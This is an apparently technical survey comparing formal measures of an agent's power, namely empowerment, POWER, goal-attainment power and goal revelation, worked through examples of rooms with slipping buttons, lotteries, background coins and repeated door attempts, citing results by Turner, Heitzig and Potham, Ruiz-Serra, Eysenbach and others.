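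The remaining axiom, preference for reliability, requires the score to rise when probability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a person can attain each of two goals with probability 0.7, and a change in the world raises one probability to 1 and lowers the other to 0.4. With ζ = 1 the score stays the same, because the probabilities still sum to 1.4. With ζ = 2 the sum of squares rises from 0.98 to 1.16. The score rises with every such shift only if the exponent ζ is above 1.

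One can reasonably reject this axiom. Welfare economists usually require the opposite for incomes, counting a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement. Someone who turns out to have the second goal is worse off after the shift, and the measure does not depend on assuming that they have the first.

Heitzig and Potham give a more persuasive example, and the measures disagree on it. A person chooses either between two certain outcomes or between two coin tosses. Suppose one coin toss leads to state 1 or 2 and the other to state 3 or 4. The person can reach each state with probability at most 0.5, so the maximum probabilities sum to 2, the same as for two buttons that reliably lead to states 1 and 2. With ζ = 2, the coin tosses score 0 bits and the buttons score 1 bit. POWER with uniform rewards also ranks the buttons higher, at 0.667 against 0.617 for the coin tosses.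 Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the final state always shows which coin the person tossed.

No axiom requires a particular exponent above 1. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 partly by symmetry. A person who can choose any of k outcomes for sure scores log₂ k. If the outcome is completely random whatever the person does, the score is (1−ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ = 2. They interpret these scores as the person having all the power in the first case and nature having it all in the second. With ζ = 2, a room with four buttons that each lead to a random state therefore scores −2 bits, while a room with a single button that always leads to state 1 scores 0. The agent has no influence in either room, and empowerment and POWER each give both rooms the same score (0 bits and 0.5, respectively).

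The case ζ = 2 also has a more concrete reading, because the square of C_g is the chance that a person would succeed in both of two independent attempts at the same goal. With the four buttons that slip 30% of the time, that chance is 0.7², or 0.49, for every goal. With two reliable buttons, it is 0.5 for a random goal, since two of the four goals are always attained and the other two never are. The reliable pair therefore scores slightly higher at ζ = 2, with 1 bit against 0.97 bits for the slipping buttons.

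### Goal-attainment power as a ceiling on empowerment

Suppose the agent acts once, each final state is a separate goal, and the agent always picks the best action for its goal. The probability of attaining state s is then its maximum reaching probability, M_s. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with ζ = 1, goal-attainment power is at least as large as empowerment:

log₂ Σ M_s ≥ max I(A;S).

For any ζ of at least 1, they prove that

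log₂ Σ M_s^ζ ≥ max [ I(A;S) − (ζ−1) H(S|A) ],

where both maxima are over the agent's habits of choosing. The right-hand side is a version of empowerment with a penalty for the randomness that remains once one knows the action.

A shorter proof than theirs takes two steps. For a given habit, let p(s) be the overall probability of state s. The quantity in square brackets is the average, over actions and their results, of log₂(P(s|a)^ζ / p(s)). No action produces state s with a probability above M_s, so replacing P(s|a) with M_s cannot lower this average. The new average is that of log₂(M_s^ζ / p(s)) over the final states. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, which here is log₂ Σ M_s^ζ.

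The gap comes from the first step, which is an equality if every result of an action is at least as likely under that action as under any other. With the four slipping buttons, however, 30% of presses slip to a state that another button produces seven times as often, with probability 0.7 instead of 0.1. These slips account for 0.3 × log₂ 7, or 0.84 bits, which is the entire difference between goal-attainment power at ζ = 1 (1.49 bits) and empowerment (0.64 bits).

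| Room with four possible goals | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 1 | Empowerment with penalty, ζ = 2 | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reliable buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four buttons, 30% slip | 0.64 | 1.49 | −0.71 | 0.97 |
| Two coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four buttons with random results | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

All figures are in bits. In every row, the second figure is at least the first and the fourth is at least the third. But at ζ = 2, goal-attainment power is below ordinary empowerment for the coin tosses and the random buttons. The simple inequality holds at ζ = 1, but Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out that value.

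The proof also covers only a single choice. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of choices. The inequality can fail for people who make mistakes, and even where it holds, it does not determine which of two rooms is better. For example, the slipping buttons have less empowerment than the reliable pair but more goal-attainment power at ζ = 1, which is consistent with the inequality.

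### What the outcome reveals about the goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect attainment and empowerment through a quantity that lies between them. Imagine an observer who knows that a person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and who watches what happens. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the observer learns about the goal, on average, from the sequence of states. The main theorem is a chain:

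floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

The upper bound holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Pursuing goals is one way to use the channel from actions to states, and empowerment is the most information that any use of that channel could produce. Over several steps, the proof is harder because the person's actions also respond to earlier states. For instance, a person could choose an action to indicate whether a random event matched their goal. The action would then carry information about the goal without having affected anything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which counts only what the actions so far contribute to each new state.

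For the lower bound, suppose the observer always guesses that the person wanted whatever goal they attained. This requires that no outcome satisfies two goals at once. The guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so the observer's error rate is at most

e = 1 − (1/N) Σ C_g^ζ.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain when someone can guess correctly that often. It gives

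floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N−1),

where h is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event. If e is above the error rate of a random guess, the floor is zero. A higher ζ gives a weaker guarantee: for the slipping buttons the floor is 0.64 bits at ζ = 1 and 0.19 at ζ = 2.

| Room with four possible goals, ζ = 1 | Floor (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, 30% slip | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
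| Four buttons, 25% jam in one shared state | 0.79 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two reliable buttons | 0.21 | 0.81 or 1 | 1 |

The three quantities are equal when slips spread evenly over the other goals. The floor is too pessimistic when there is a shared jam state, because Fano's inequality assumes the least informative kind of failure. The reliable pair has two figures for goal revelation because an agent with an unattainable goal might press either button. The pair never has the highest floor in these comparisons, although its empowerment is higher than that of the slipping buttons. Attainment and empowerment can therefore rank two rooms in opposite orders even though each room satisfies the chain.

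The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four goals and three steps in which to act. Under one of an assisting robot's policies, the person can flip any one of seven switches or wait at each step, but cannot attain any of the goals. Eight choices at each of three steps give 9 bits of empowerment. Under another policy, the switches don't work, but the person can enter any one of four rooms, which are the four goals, at any of the three steps or not at all. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first policy. The example contains no randomness. The measures disagree because the list of goals leaves out the switches. POWER with an independent random reward for every state would count the switches too.

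Nor does revelation guarantee attainment, since permuted controls reveal a person's goal as well as working ones do.

A second floor allows goals to overlap. It uses only two rates, which one could estimate from records of past interactions: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how often the same outcomes would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Suppose the goals in the slipping room are the six pairs of states, such as "end in state 1 or state 2". A person attains such a goal 80% of the time, because some slips lead to the other acceptable state, while a random outcome satisfies half the goals. The floor is the relative entropy between these two rates, 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.28 bits.

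### How close the bounds are in random situations

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random one-step situations, in which the rank correlation between empowerment and the attainment floor averaged 0.58. The averages also show how tight the chain usually is. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. So pursuing goals used about 85% of the available capacity, and the floor guaranteed a little over half of the information that outcomes revealed.

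Identifying one of five equally likely goals takes 2.32 bits of information, so an observer typically remained uncertain about most of the goal. Random outcomes caused nearly all of that uncertainty (1.69 bits). Another 0.14 bits came from goals that shared the same best action, which happened in a third of the situations.

In groups of 50 situations, goal revelation and the floor ranked the same situation first 41.8% of the time, and empowerment and goal revelation did so 57.8% of the time. Two unrelated rankings would agree on the best situation only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they liken it to a coin flip. Most of the disagreements were also small. On average, the situation with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the one with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

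The measures agreed less in situations with more outcomes and actions. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The correlation between goal revelation and the floor fell from 0.69 to 0.56.

The set-up favours agreement because the agent has nothing useless to control, the controls are never permuted, and the simulated person never makes a mistake. All the situations in a group also have the same number of actions and the same typical amount of noise. Such a group would rarely include a choice between a few reliable options and many unreliable ones, which is where the measures reversed in the button rooms.

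### One shape, measured in several ways

Geometry explains why the order reverses better than the bounds do. With four final states, each button's outcome probabilities can be plotted as a point in a tetrahedron, where each corner represents one final state occurring with certainty. An agent can achieve any point between the buttons' points by choosing buttons at random with the right probabilities. The achievable distributions therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.

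Four perfect buttons give the whole tetrahedron. Slips shrink it towards the centre, to 60% of its original width at a slip rate of 30%. Two reliable buttons give one edge of the tetrahedron, and the two coin tosses give a line between the midpoints of opposite edges.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) applies the same picture to worlds with many steps. Each point gives the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state, and every corner of the polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy.

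Each measure of power describes this shape differently:

- Possible reachability counts the outcomes that have a probability above zero somewhere in the polytope.
- The maximum reaching probability of an outcome is how far the polytope extends towards that outcome's corner. Goal-attainment power raises these distances to the power ζ and adds them up.
- A reward function defines a direction, and its optimal value is how far the polytope extends in that direction. POWER averages this over random reward functions.
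- Empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the polytope, if one measures distance by relative entropy.

The relative entropy of a distribution p from a distribution q is D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂(p(s)/q(s)). Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that

Empowerment = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q),

where p is any achievable distribution and q is the centre of the ball. They prove this for policies that can respond to events, with the outcome taken at a random stopping time, and for a single press it reduces to a standard fact about channels. For the slipping buttons, the centre gives each state a probability of 1/4, and the distance to each corner of the polytope is 0.7 log₂ 2.8 + 0.3 log₂ 0.4, or 0.64 bits. For the reliable pair, the centre is the midpoint of the edge, and each end is log₂ 2 = 1 bit away.

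An edge is long but has no width. Its lack of width doesn't reduce empowerment, because the radius depends only on the most distant points. POWER averages over all directions, and most random reward functions depend partly on states that the edge doesn't reach. The small tetrahedron is shorter but extends in three dimensions, so its average is slightly higher. Ji and colleagues construct the same kind of reversal with two targets the agent can reach reliably and three it often misses.

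They also prove that empowerment guarantees some ability to collect reward. Let the reward of each state be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. If the agent sees the rewards before choosing, its expected reward is at least

I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.805,

where I is the mutual information in natural units. Applied to the four final states, this guarantees about 0.34 for the reliable pair and 0.22 for the slipping buttons. The actual averages are 1.13 and 1.24, in the opposite order. In Ji and colleagues' own examples, the guarantee became tighter as actions gained more control over the outcome and looser as the number of targets grew.

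No such guarantee holds for continuous states with rewards that vary smoothly. In the sliding block example, if the agent's aims have a standard deviation of 1 mm and the error has a standard deviation of 0.001 mm, the Gaussian formula gives about 10 bits, as much as roughly a thousand reliable buttons. But nearly all the positions lie within a few millimetres of each other, so an agent whose reward hardly changes over a centimetre gains almost nothing from choosing between them. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for smooth rewards becomes as small as one likes.

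### Actions that empowerment leaves out

Maximising information does not prepare an agent for every goal, because only the corners of the polytope that touch the surface of the smallest ball contribute to capacity. An action whose distribution lies strictly inside the ball gets probability zero, even if it is the best action for some goal.

Suppose a room has three final states and two buttons. Button 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. Button 2 leads to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. Empowerment is 0.8 bits. A third button is then added that leads to state 3 with probability 0.6 and to each of the others with probability 0.2. Its distance from the centre of the ball is 0.55 bits, so it lies inside the ball and empowerment stays at exactly 0.8 bits. But the maximum probability of reaching state 3 rises from 0.2 to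 0.6, and POWER with uniform rewards rises from 0.633 to 0.656. An agent that practised only the actions that maximise information would never press the new button.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove the general result for algorithms that teach an agent a set of skills (policies) before it has a reward function. Every corner of the polytope is optimal for some reward function, and a polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Maximising information produces at most |S| different skills, except in special cases where more corners lie at the same distance from the centre. With 4 actions and 10 states, the limit is therefore 10 skills outside those special cases, while the polytope can have up to about a million corners.

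The skills it does produce are each optimal for some reward function. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the centre of the ball is the best starting point for an agent that must later adapt to the worst possible reward function, if adapting is penalised by the relative entropy between the agent's old and new state distributions. They call this model of learning idealised because it assumes that an agent can adjust its state distribution directly, without discovering which actions would produce the change.

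### One press and many presses

Capacity is a rate over many uses of a channel, and a single use can be much less reliable. Suppose an agent in the room with 30% slips sends one yes-or-no message by pressing button 1 for yes and button 2 for no. An observer who sees state 3 or 4 has to guess, and the observer is wrong in 20% of all attempts. If the agent presses the same button in three separate copies of the room, the error rate falls to about 9%.

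Repetition is inefficient because each gain in reliability for a single message takes more presses. Codes that come close to 0.64 bits per press instead use a long series of presses to distinguish many possible messages.

A person who used the panel every day would benefit from such codes only if their goal depended on a series of results taken together. If they want a particular state each day, they will get it 70% of the time, however many days they use the panel. Coding can protect a message because the receiver combines many unreliable results into one decision, but tomorrow's result does not undo a slip that puts the person in the wrong state today.

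Goal-attainment power at ζ = 1 directly describes a single use. Raising 2 to this value and dividing by the number of goals gives the chance that one attempt at a random goal succeeds, which is 0.7 for the slipping buttons and 0.5 for the reliable pair. This figure is more relevant for a one-off choice among those four goals.

### Small noise and exact symmetry

Randomness also affects theorems about POWER, even when it hardly changes POWER itself. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a later version of the power-seeking paper by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), proves that a state with more options than another has at least as much POWER for most ways of assigning rewards. The theorem requires the first state's options to contain an exact copy of the second's, after swapping the labels of some states.

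Suppose one room has four perfect buttons, which lead to states 1 to 4, and another has two, which lead to states 5 and 6. Swapping 5 with 1 and 6 with 2 turns the smaller room's options into part of the larger room's. If an assignment of rewards makes the smaller room better, swapping the rewards in the same way makes the larger room better. The smaller room therefore can't be better under more than half of the rearrangements of the rewards.

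This argument fails if the four buttons slip 1% of the time, because no button then leads to any state with certainty, and the larger room no longer contains a copy of the smaller one. But the larger room's POWER with uniform rewards falls only from 0.800 to 0.796, still far above the smaller room's 0.667.

Slips can make the theorem's conclusion false, as well as invalidate its proof. Suppose one bad state has a reward of 0 and every other state has a reward of 1. If the bad state is one of states 1 to 4, the agent in the larger room can't be sure of avoiding it, because whichever button it presses might slip there. Its best expected reward is 0.997, while the agent in the smaller room gets 1. If the bad state is anywhere else, both agents get 1. The smaller room therefore does better under four of the rearrangements and never does worse, whereas without slips the two rooms would always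 tie. The same happens at any slip rate above zero.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy, and they leave cases of near-symmetry to future work. But for a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, changing where an action leads in 1% of cases changes its expected reward by at most 0.01. Such a slip can therefore reverse the order of two rooms only for reward functions under which their values were already within 0.01 of each other.

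## Regions where noise decides the outcome

A slip takes away part of an agent's control over a result. In some places chance takes away all of it, as on a sheet of ice where steering has no effect. In other places the agent controls one part of the world while another part fluctuates on its own. These two situations affect the measures differently.

### A lottery and a fixed fate

Suppose every button in a room sends the agent to one of the same 100 final states with equal probability. In a second room, every button leads to the same final state. The agent's choice makes no difference in either room. In a third room with two buttons, the choice makes only a small difference, because each button leads to its own final state 55% of the time and to the other button's state 45% of the time.

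| Room | Empowerment (bits) | Possible final states | Sum of maximum reaching probabilities | POWER | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | −6.64 |
| Fixed fate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two buttons, 45% slip | 0.007 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.517 | −0.73 |

Empowerment is the same in both rooms, and so is POWER, as was the case with the four buttons with random results and the single certain button. In the lottery, H(S) and H(S|A) are both log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and with the fixed fate both are zero, so the mutual information, which is the difference between them, is zero in each room. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes mutual information as a measure of both the variety of achievable outcomes and how far the agent controls them. The lottery has many possible outcomes, but the agent has no control over which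 one occurs, and the fixed fate has only one possible outcome.

All actions in a given room have the same outcome probabilities, which sum to 1, so the maximum reaching probabilities also sum to 1 in both rooms. With uniform rewards, the lottery is worth the average of 100 rewards and the fixed fate is worth a single reward. Both values average 0.5 over all goals.

The lottery and the fixed fate differ in only two columns. The lottery has 100 times as many possible states, and its goal-attainment power at ζ = 2 is 6.64 bits lower. Heitzig and Potham avoid negative scores by requiring every state, including the person's current one, to belong to some goal. If the starting room counts as one goal already attained, the lottery scores 0.01 bits, the weak buttons 0.68 and the fixed fate 1, so the order stays the same.

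### What an agent would do at the border

Suppose an agent in a corridor can enter any of the three rooms and picks the one with the highest score. If the score is the number of possible states, the agent picks the lottery, where it has the least influence over what happens. It would pick the lottery even over a room with 99 reliable buttons.

An agent that maximises empowerment, POWER or the sum of maximum reaching probabilities chooses the door with the two weak buttons, because only that door gives it any influence over the outcome. If that door is locked, the agent has no reason to prefer either the lottery door or the fixed-fate door. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. The two remaining doors have equal expected POWER, so by this definition choosing either one seeks more POWER than choosing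 the other.

With ζ = 2, an agent that maximises goal-attainment power chooses a certain outcome over a pair of buttons whenever the buttons slip more than 29% of the time, even though the certain outcome leaves it no choice.

Access to a lottery can add to an agent's power, even though the agent has no influence once the draw starts. Suppose one button in the corridor leads to a fixed final state and another starts the draw among 100 other states. An observer can always tell from the final state which button the agent pressed, so the corridor has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as if both buttons led to fixed states. POWER is 0.625, compared with 0.667 for two fixed states. The lottery is worth roughly 0.5 for almost any goal, so it is a useful fallback when the fixed state serves the agent's goal badly.

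### Whether the tie is a fault

The tie between the lottery and the fixed fate seems correct as a measure of control, since nothing would change if someone secretly disconnected the buttons in either room. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) offers some support from psychology. It cites Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, according to which people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random outcomes or none. That puts the two rooms in one category, though it doesn't show that people dislike them equally.

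The tie is harder to defend if the score is meant to measure how good a situation is. Salge and colleagues wrote in their 2013 survey that, from the standpoint of the measure, zero empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death. An agent with no other motive would therefore be indifferent between a draw among 100 pleasant outcomes and certain destruction. POWER also fails to distinguish the lottery from the fixed fate, but for a different reason, because it averages over goals. For about 95% of random reward functions, the lottery is worth between 0.44 and 0.56, while the fixed fate is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Almost every agent would therefore clearly prefer one room, but half would prefer the lottery and half the fixed fate, so their preferences cancel in the average.

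A different average would break the tie, and the winner would depend on one's attitude to risk. Averaging the square roots of the values, which gives extra weight to goals that do badly, yields 0.707 for the lottery and 0.667 for the fixed fate. Averaging the squares yields 0.251 for the lottery and 0.333 for the fixed fate. Heitzig and Potham's preference for reliability fits averaging the squares. Someone who wanted to protect people against the worst outcome for their goals, without knowing those goals, could reasonably average the square roots instead.

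### A coin in the background

In the second situation, the agent has two reliable buttons that turn a lamp red or green. Elsewhere in the room, a fair coin lands heads or tails whatever the agent does. Both the lamp and the coin then stay as they are. The final state includes both, so there are four possible final states instead of two.

The coin leaves empowerment at 1 bit. If Y is the part of the state that the agent controls and E is an independent background, then

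I(A;Y,E) = I(A;Y) + I(A;E|Y) = I(A;Y),

because the background gives no information about the action, even to someone who has seen the lamp. In terms of entropy, the coin adds 1 bit to H(S) and 1 bit to H(S|A), and the two cancel. The same holds if the buttons slip, or if the background is a thousand coins.

| Background coins | Empowerment (bits) | Possible final states | Sum of maximum reaching probabilities | Their average | POWER, separate reward for each full state | POWER, rewards ignore the coins |
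|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.582 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,048 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.505 | 0.667 |

Each coin doubles the number of possible states but leaves the sum of maximum reaching probabilities at 2, because it only divides the probability of an outcome among more detailed versions of it. "Red" had a maximum probability of 1, and "red and heads" and "red and tails" each have a maximum probability of 0.5. The average over all states therefore falls, so any score that uses the average depends on how much irrelevant detail the modeller included.

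These figures assume that each coin lands once. If someone keeps tossing a coin after the lamp is set, an agent that chose red will eventually see both "red and heads" and "red and tails". With one coin and no time limit, all four full states then have a maximum reaching probability of 1, and the sum rises to 4. The agent's abilities haven't changed, and the sum rises only because the coin has time to land both ways.

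POWER falls if every full state gets its own independent reward. The reward for a red lamp is then the average of two random numbers, one for heads and one for tails, and so is the reward for a green lamp. Averages of random numbers lie closer together than the numbers themselves, so there is less to gain by choosing between them. Let U₁ to U₄ be independent uniform rewards. The gain over the no-choice value of 0.5 is

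½ E|(U₁+U₂)/2 − (U₃+U₄)/2| = 7/60,

or 0.117, compared with 1/6, or 0.167, without the coin. Each further pair of coins roughly halves the gain. A single coin that never touches the lamp reduces POWER by as much as making both buttons slip 15% of the time. Empowerment is 1 bit with the coin and 0.39 with the slips.

POWER drops because the rewards are independent, so a goal's preference between red and green when the coin shows heads is unrelated to its preference when the coin shows tails. Half the time the two preferences conflict, and the agent has to compromise because it presses before the coin lands. In the separate case where the agent sees the coin before pressing, POWER returns to 0.667. If the rewards depend only on the lamp, the preferences never conflict and POWER stays at 0.667. Rewards can also depend on the coin without causing a drop, as long as the coin never changes which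 colour is better. For example, someone who hopes for heads and also likes red loses nothing by having to choose the colour first.

Actual goals are probably closer to the second kind than the first. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. With independent rewards, a goal would depend on every particle, and a sufficiently detailed model of the room would bring POWER close to 0.5 for everyone in it. This effect can change how rooms rank by POWER. A room with three reliable buttons and two coins in the background has a POWER of about 0.62, less than a room with two reliable buttons and no coins.

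Goal-attainment power depends on the choice of goals in the same way. The scores of unconnected games add up, so one can score the coin separately. If its goals are "heads" and "tails", each has an attainment probability of 0.5, and the coin contributes log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or −1 bit, at ζ = 2. A coin fixed at heads would contribute 0. Adding ten fair coins would therefore lower the lamp room's score from 1 bit to −9 bits. If no goal involves the coins, the score stays at 1 bit.

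### Harmless noise and scrambled controls

Suppose the coin, which still lands after the agent has pressed a button, can change what the buttons do. If it lands heads, they work normally, and if it lands tails, the red button turns the lamp green and the green button turns it red. The agent now has no influence over the colour, which is red half the time whatever it does.

The transition table is still the same as for the harmless coin, apart from the names of the states. In both rooms, one button leads to either of two full states with equal probability, and the other button does the same for the remaining two. Any measure that depends only on the table and treats every full state alike must therefore give both rooms the same score.

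| | Harmless coin | Scrambling coin |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, agent sees lamp and coin (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment, agent sees only the lamp (bits) | 1 | 0 |
| POWER, separate reward for each full state | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| POWER, rewards depend only on the lamp | 0.667 | 0.5 |

With the scrambling coin, someone who sees both the lamp and the coin can work out which button the agent pressed. The agent therefore has a full bit of empowerment, but this doesn't help it turn the lamp red. The measures distinguish the two rooms only after someone specifies which part of the state matters, by restricting either the sensor or the rewards. Empowerment's immunity to background noise therefore doesn't prove that the agent controls anything it cares about, or even any single feature of the world.

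### A theorem about ignoring the background

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, build this missing information into the model. They divide the state into three parts and assume that the transition probabilities factor accordingly:

P(y′,w′,e′|y,w,e,a) = P(y′|y,w,a) · P(w′|w) · P(e′|e).

The agent's actions affect only y. What happens to y also depends on w, whereas e affects only its own future. For a sailing boat, y might be its position, w the wind and e the shapes of the clouds. The harmless coin belongs in e, but the scrambling coin doesn't because it changes the lamp.

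An older grid-world experiment shows why w needs a category of its own. The survey by Salge and colleagues describes a box that the agent cannot push. Empowerment is lower near the box because the box blocks the way, but in any given cell it is the same whether or not the agent can see the box. An agent therefore gains no empowerment from seeing something it cannot control, even though that thing can limit what the agent can do.

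Bastankhah and colleagues use a version of empowerment in which the channel's input is a skill, meaning a complete policy, and its output is the state at a random later time. They prove that the agent can maximise the mutual information between the two by choosing, with suitable probabilities, among only those policies that ignore e.

The proof has to deal with policies that react to the background, e, because these reactions correlate e with the part of the world the agent controls. Someone who knew the final background might then learn more about the skill from the rest of the final state. Bastankhah and colleagues take the final background for which the rest of the state gives the most information about the skill. They then replace each policy with one that never looks at e and instead uses random values generated as if e were heading for that final value. The new policies do at least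 as well as the old ones did on average. They change over time, but a standard theorem provides fixed policies that spend the same discounted share of time in each state.

The argument also includes the stronger claim that e adds nothing to the capacity. This holds if the observer looks at a fixed time, but it can fail at a random time, because e may reveal how much time has passed. Suppose the red button starts the lamp on the sequence red, green, red, green, and the green button starts the opposite sequence. With γ = 0.9, an observer who looks at a random moment sees the chosen colour 52.6% of the time, so empowerment is 0.002 bits. Now suppose there is also a clock on the wall that alternates between tick and tock. The clock satisfies the definition of e, yet an observer who sees both the lamp and the clock can always identify the button, so empowerment is 1 bit. A background that is random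 afresh at every step, like a repeatedly tossed coin, can't act as a clock.

### Noise in a maze, an ant and a kitchen

Bastankhah and colleagues are mainly interested in what a system learns when it is trained to maximise empowerment. In such training, one neural network carries out skills and another is trained to predict, from the first and last states, which skill was used. The second network has to summarise each state, and the researchers call this summary a representation. If the background never helps with the prediction, the shortest adequate summary leaves it out.

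Bastankhah and colleagues prove this under several assumptions. The agent sees the complete state, the guessing network is as accurate as possible, and its summaries keep only what the guess requires. The background must be able to reach any of its states from any other. The agent must choose, among equally good policies, those whose actions depend least on the state, since the theorem allows other optimal policies that react to e. The proof treats the background as independent of the rest of the final state, so the wall clock is an exception too. With an extra condition, they extend the result to backgrounds that share a cause with the controllable part, as when the same wind moves the boat and the trees on the shore.

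The experiments used three simulated environments: a point moving through a maze, a four-legged "ant", and a kitchen that the agent sees as a 64 × 64 colour image. The researchers added 5 random numbers to the 2 that describe the maze state, 10 to the ant's 29, and a noisy patch of 10 × 10 pixels to the kitchen image. The noise was correlated over time and had no effect on anything else. They trained skills with an existing algorithm, METRA, then varied one input at a time while holding the others fixed. In all three environments, the representations varied at least about 1,000 times more with the original inputs than with the noise.

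The representations kept useful information about the state and had not simply stopped responding to most of the input. In the maze, a linear formula could recover the point's position from them almost perfectly. In all three environments, a second agent trained to earn rewards using the frozen representations did much better than one trained on the raw, noisy state. The effect also held with larger networks and, in the maze, with kinds of noise that were absent from training.

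Training with the empowerment objective needed neither a reward nor data from behaviour that was mostly independent of the noise, whereas two other methods each relied on one of these. The first learns by predicting which action led from one state to another, using whatever data it receives. Its representation left out the noise when the behaviour that produced the data was mostly independent of it, but increasingly encoded the noise when the behaviour depended on it. The second method groups states by their present and future rewards. When the reward in the maze depended only on horizontal position, its representation became much less sensitive to vertical position.

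The noise in these tests was the easiest kind to ignore because it did not affect the agent's movements or obscure their results. The researchers did not compare empowerment scores with and without the noise, so the tests are evidence only about what the networks learn. The claim that capacity stays unchanged rests on the mathematics.

When the controllable part is random, the representations can miss features that affect it. Bastankhah and colleagues describe two states in which one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third action leads to J 20% of the time from the first state and 50% of the time from the second. Maximising information never uses the third action, so the two states get the same representation. Ignoring that action is harmless, because a blend of J and L is never better than the better of the two. But maximising information also ignores the extra button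 described earlier, which raised POWER without adding any empowerment, so a representation of this kind would not distinguish a room with that button from the same room without it.

"Irrelevant" in the theorem means irrelevant to control. Rain doesn't affect whether a person can pick up an umbrella, so for that choice it belongs in e, and the ideal representation would discard it. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore guarantee a sufficient representation only for rewards that do not depend on e. A second agent trained on such a representation could learn to carry an umbrella always or never, but not only when it rains.

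## Repeated attempts, deadlines and fatal errors

In most of the rooms so far, the agent could press only once. If it can try again, an unreliable action may become nearly as good as a reliable one, provided the agent has enough time and a failed try does no lasting harm.

Suppose an agent stands at a hub between a left door and a right door. Each time it tries a door, the door opens with probability p = 0.1, and the agent enters the room behind it and stays there. Otherwise the agent remains at the hub and can try either door next.

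### Trying until the door opens

An agent that keeps trying the left door fails n times in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The maximum probability of reaching the left room is therefore 1, as it is for the right room. Both would still be 1 if the doors opened once in a million tries, although the average wait would rise from ten steps to a million.

Discounted reachability does depend on the wait. Krakovna and colleagues compute it one step at a time. Let D be the discounted reachability of the left room from the hub. One step costs a factor of γ. After it, the agent is either in the room, which scores 1, or back at the hub, which scores D again:

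D = γ[p + (1−p)D], so D = γp / (1 − γ(1−p)).

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.47, and at γ = 0.99 it is 0.91.

For ten-step empowerment, the agent follows a script of ten choices between left and right. Whatever the script, it is still at the hub afterwards with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The hub therefore works like the shared jam state of the earlier room, since it shows that the agent failed but not what it was trying to do. In the remaining cases, an agent that tried the same door every time is in that door's room, which gives 1 bit. Scripts that mix the doors only blur the result, so

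Ten-step empowerment = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 bits.

An agent that could respond to events along the way would do no better, because all it could learn before arriving is that the door hasn't opened yet. Empowerment is 0.1 bits with one step and approaches 1 bit as the horizon grows.

POWER also depends on what the agent earns while it waits. Let the hub and the two rooms have independent uniform rewards. The agent always tries for the better room, whose reward averages 2/3, and the definition of POWER works out to

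POWER = (2/3)w + (1/2)(1−w), where w = p / (1 − γ(1−p)).

Here w is the share of the discounted future that the agent spends in its chosen room. If the hub gives no reward, the second term is zero.

| Discount factor γ | Discounted reachability of each room | POWER, hub has a random reward | POWER, hub earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.530 | 0.121 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.588 | 0.351 |
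| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.653 | 0.612 |
| approaching 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At γ = 0.9, an agent with a worthless hub has POWER below 0.5, the value for an agent with a single reliable button. The two right-hand columns match in the bottom row because, as Turner and colleagues explain, only the long-run average reward counts in the limit, so any reward the agent earns on the way has no effect.

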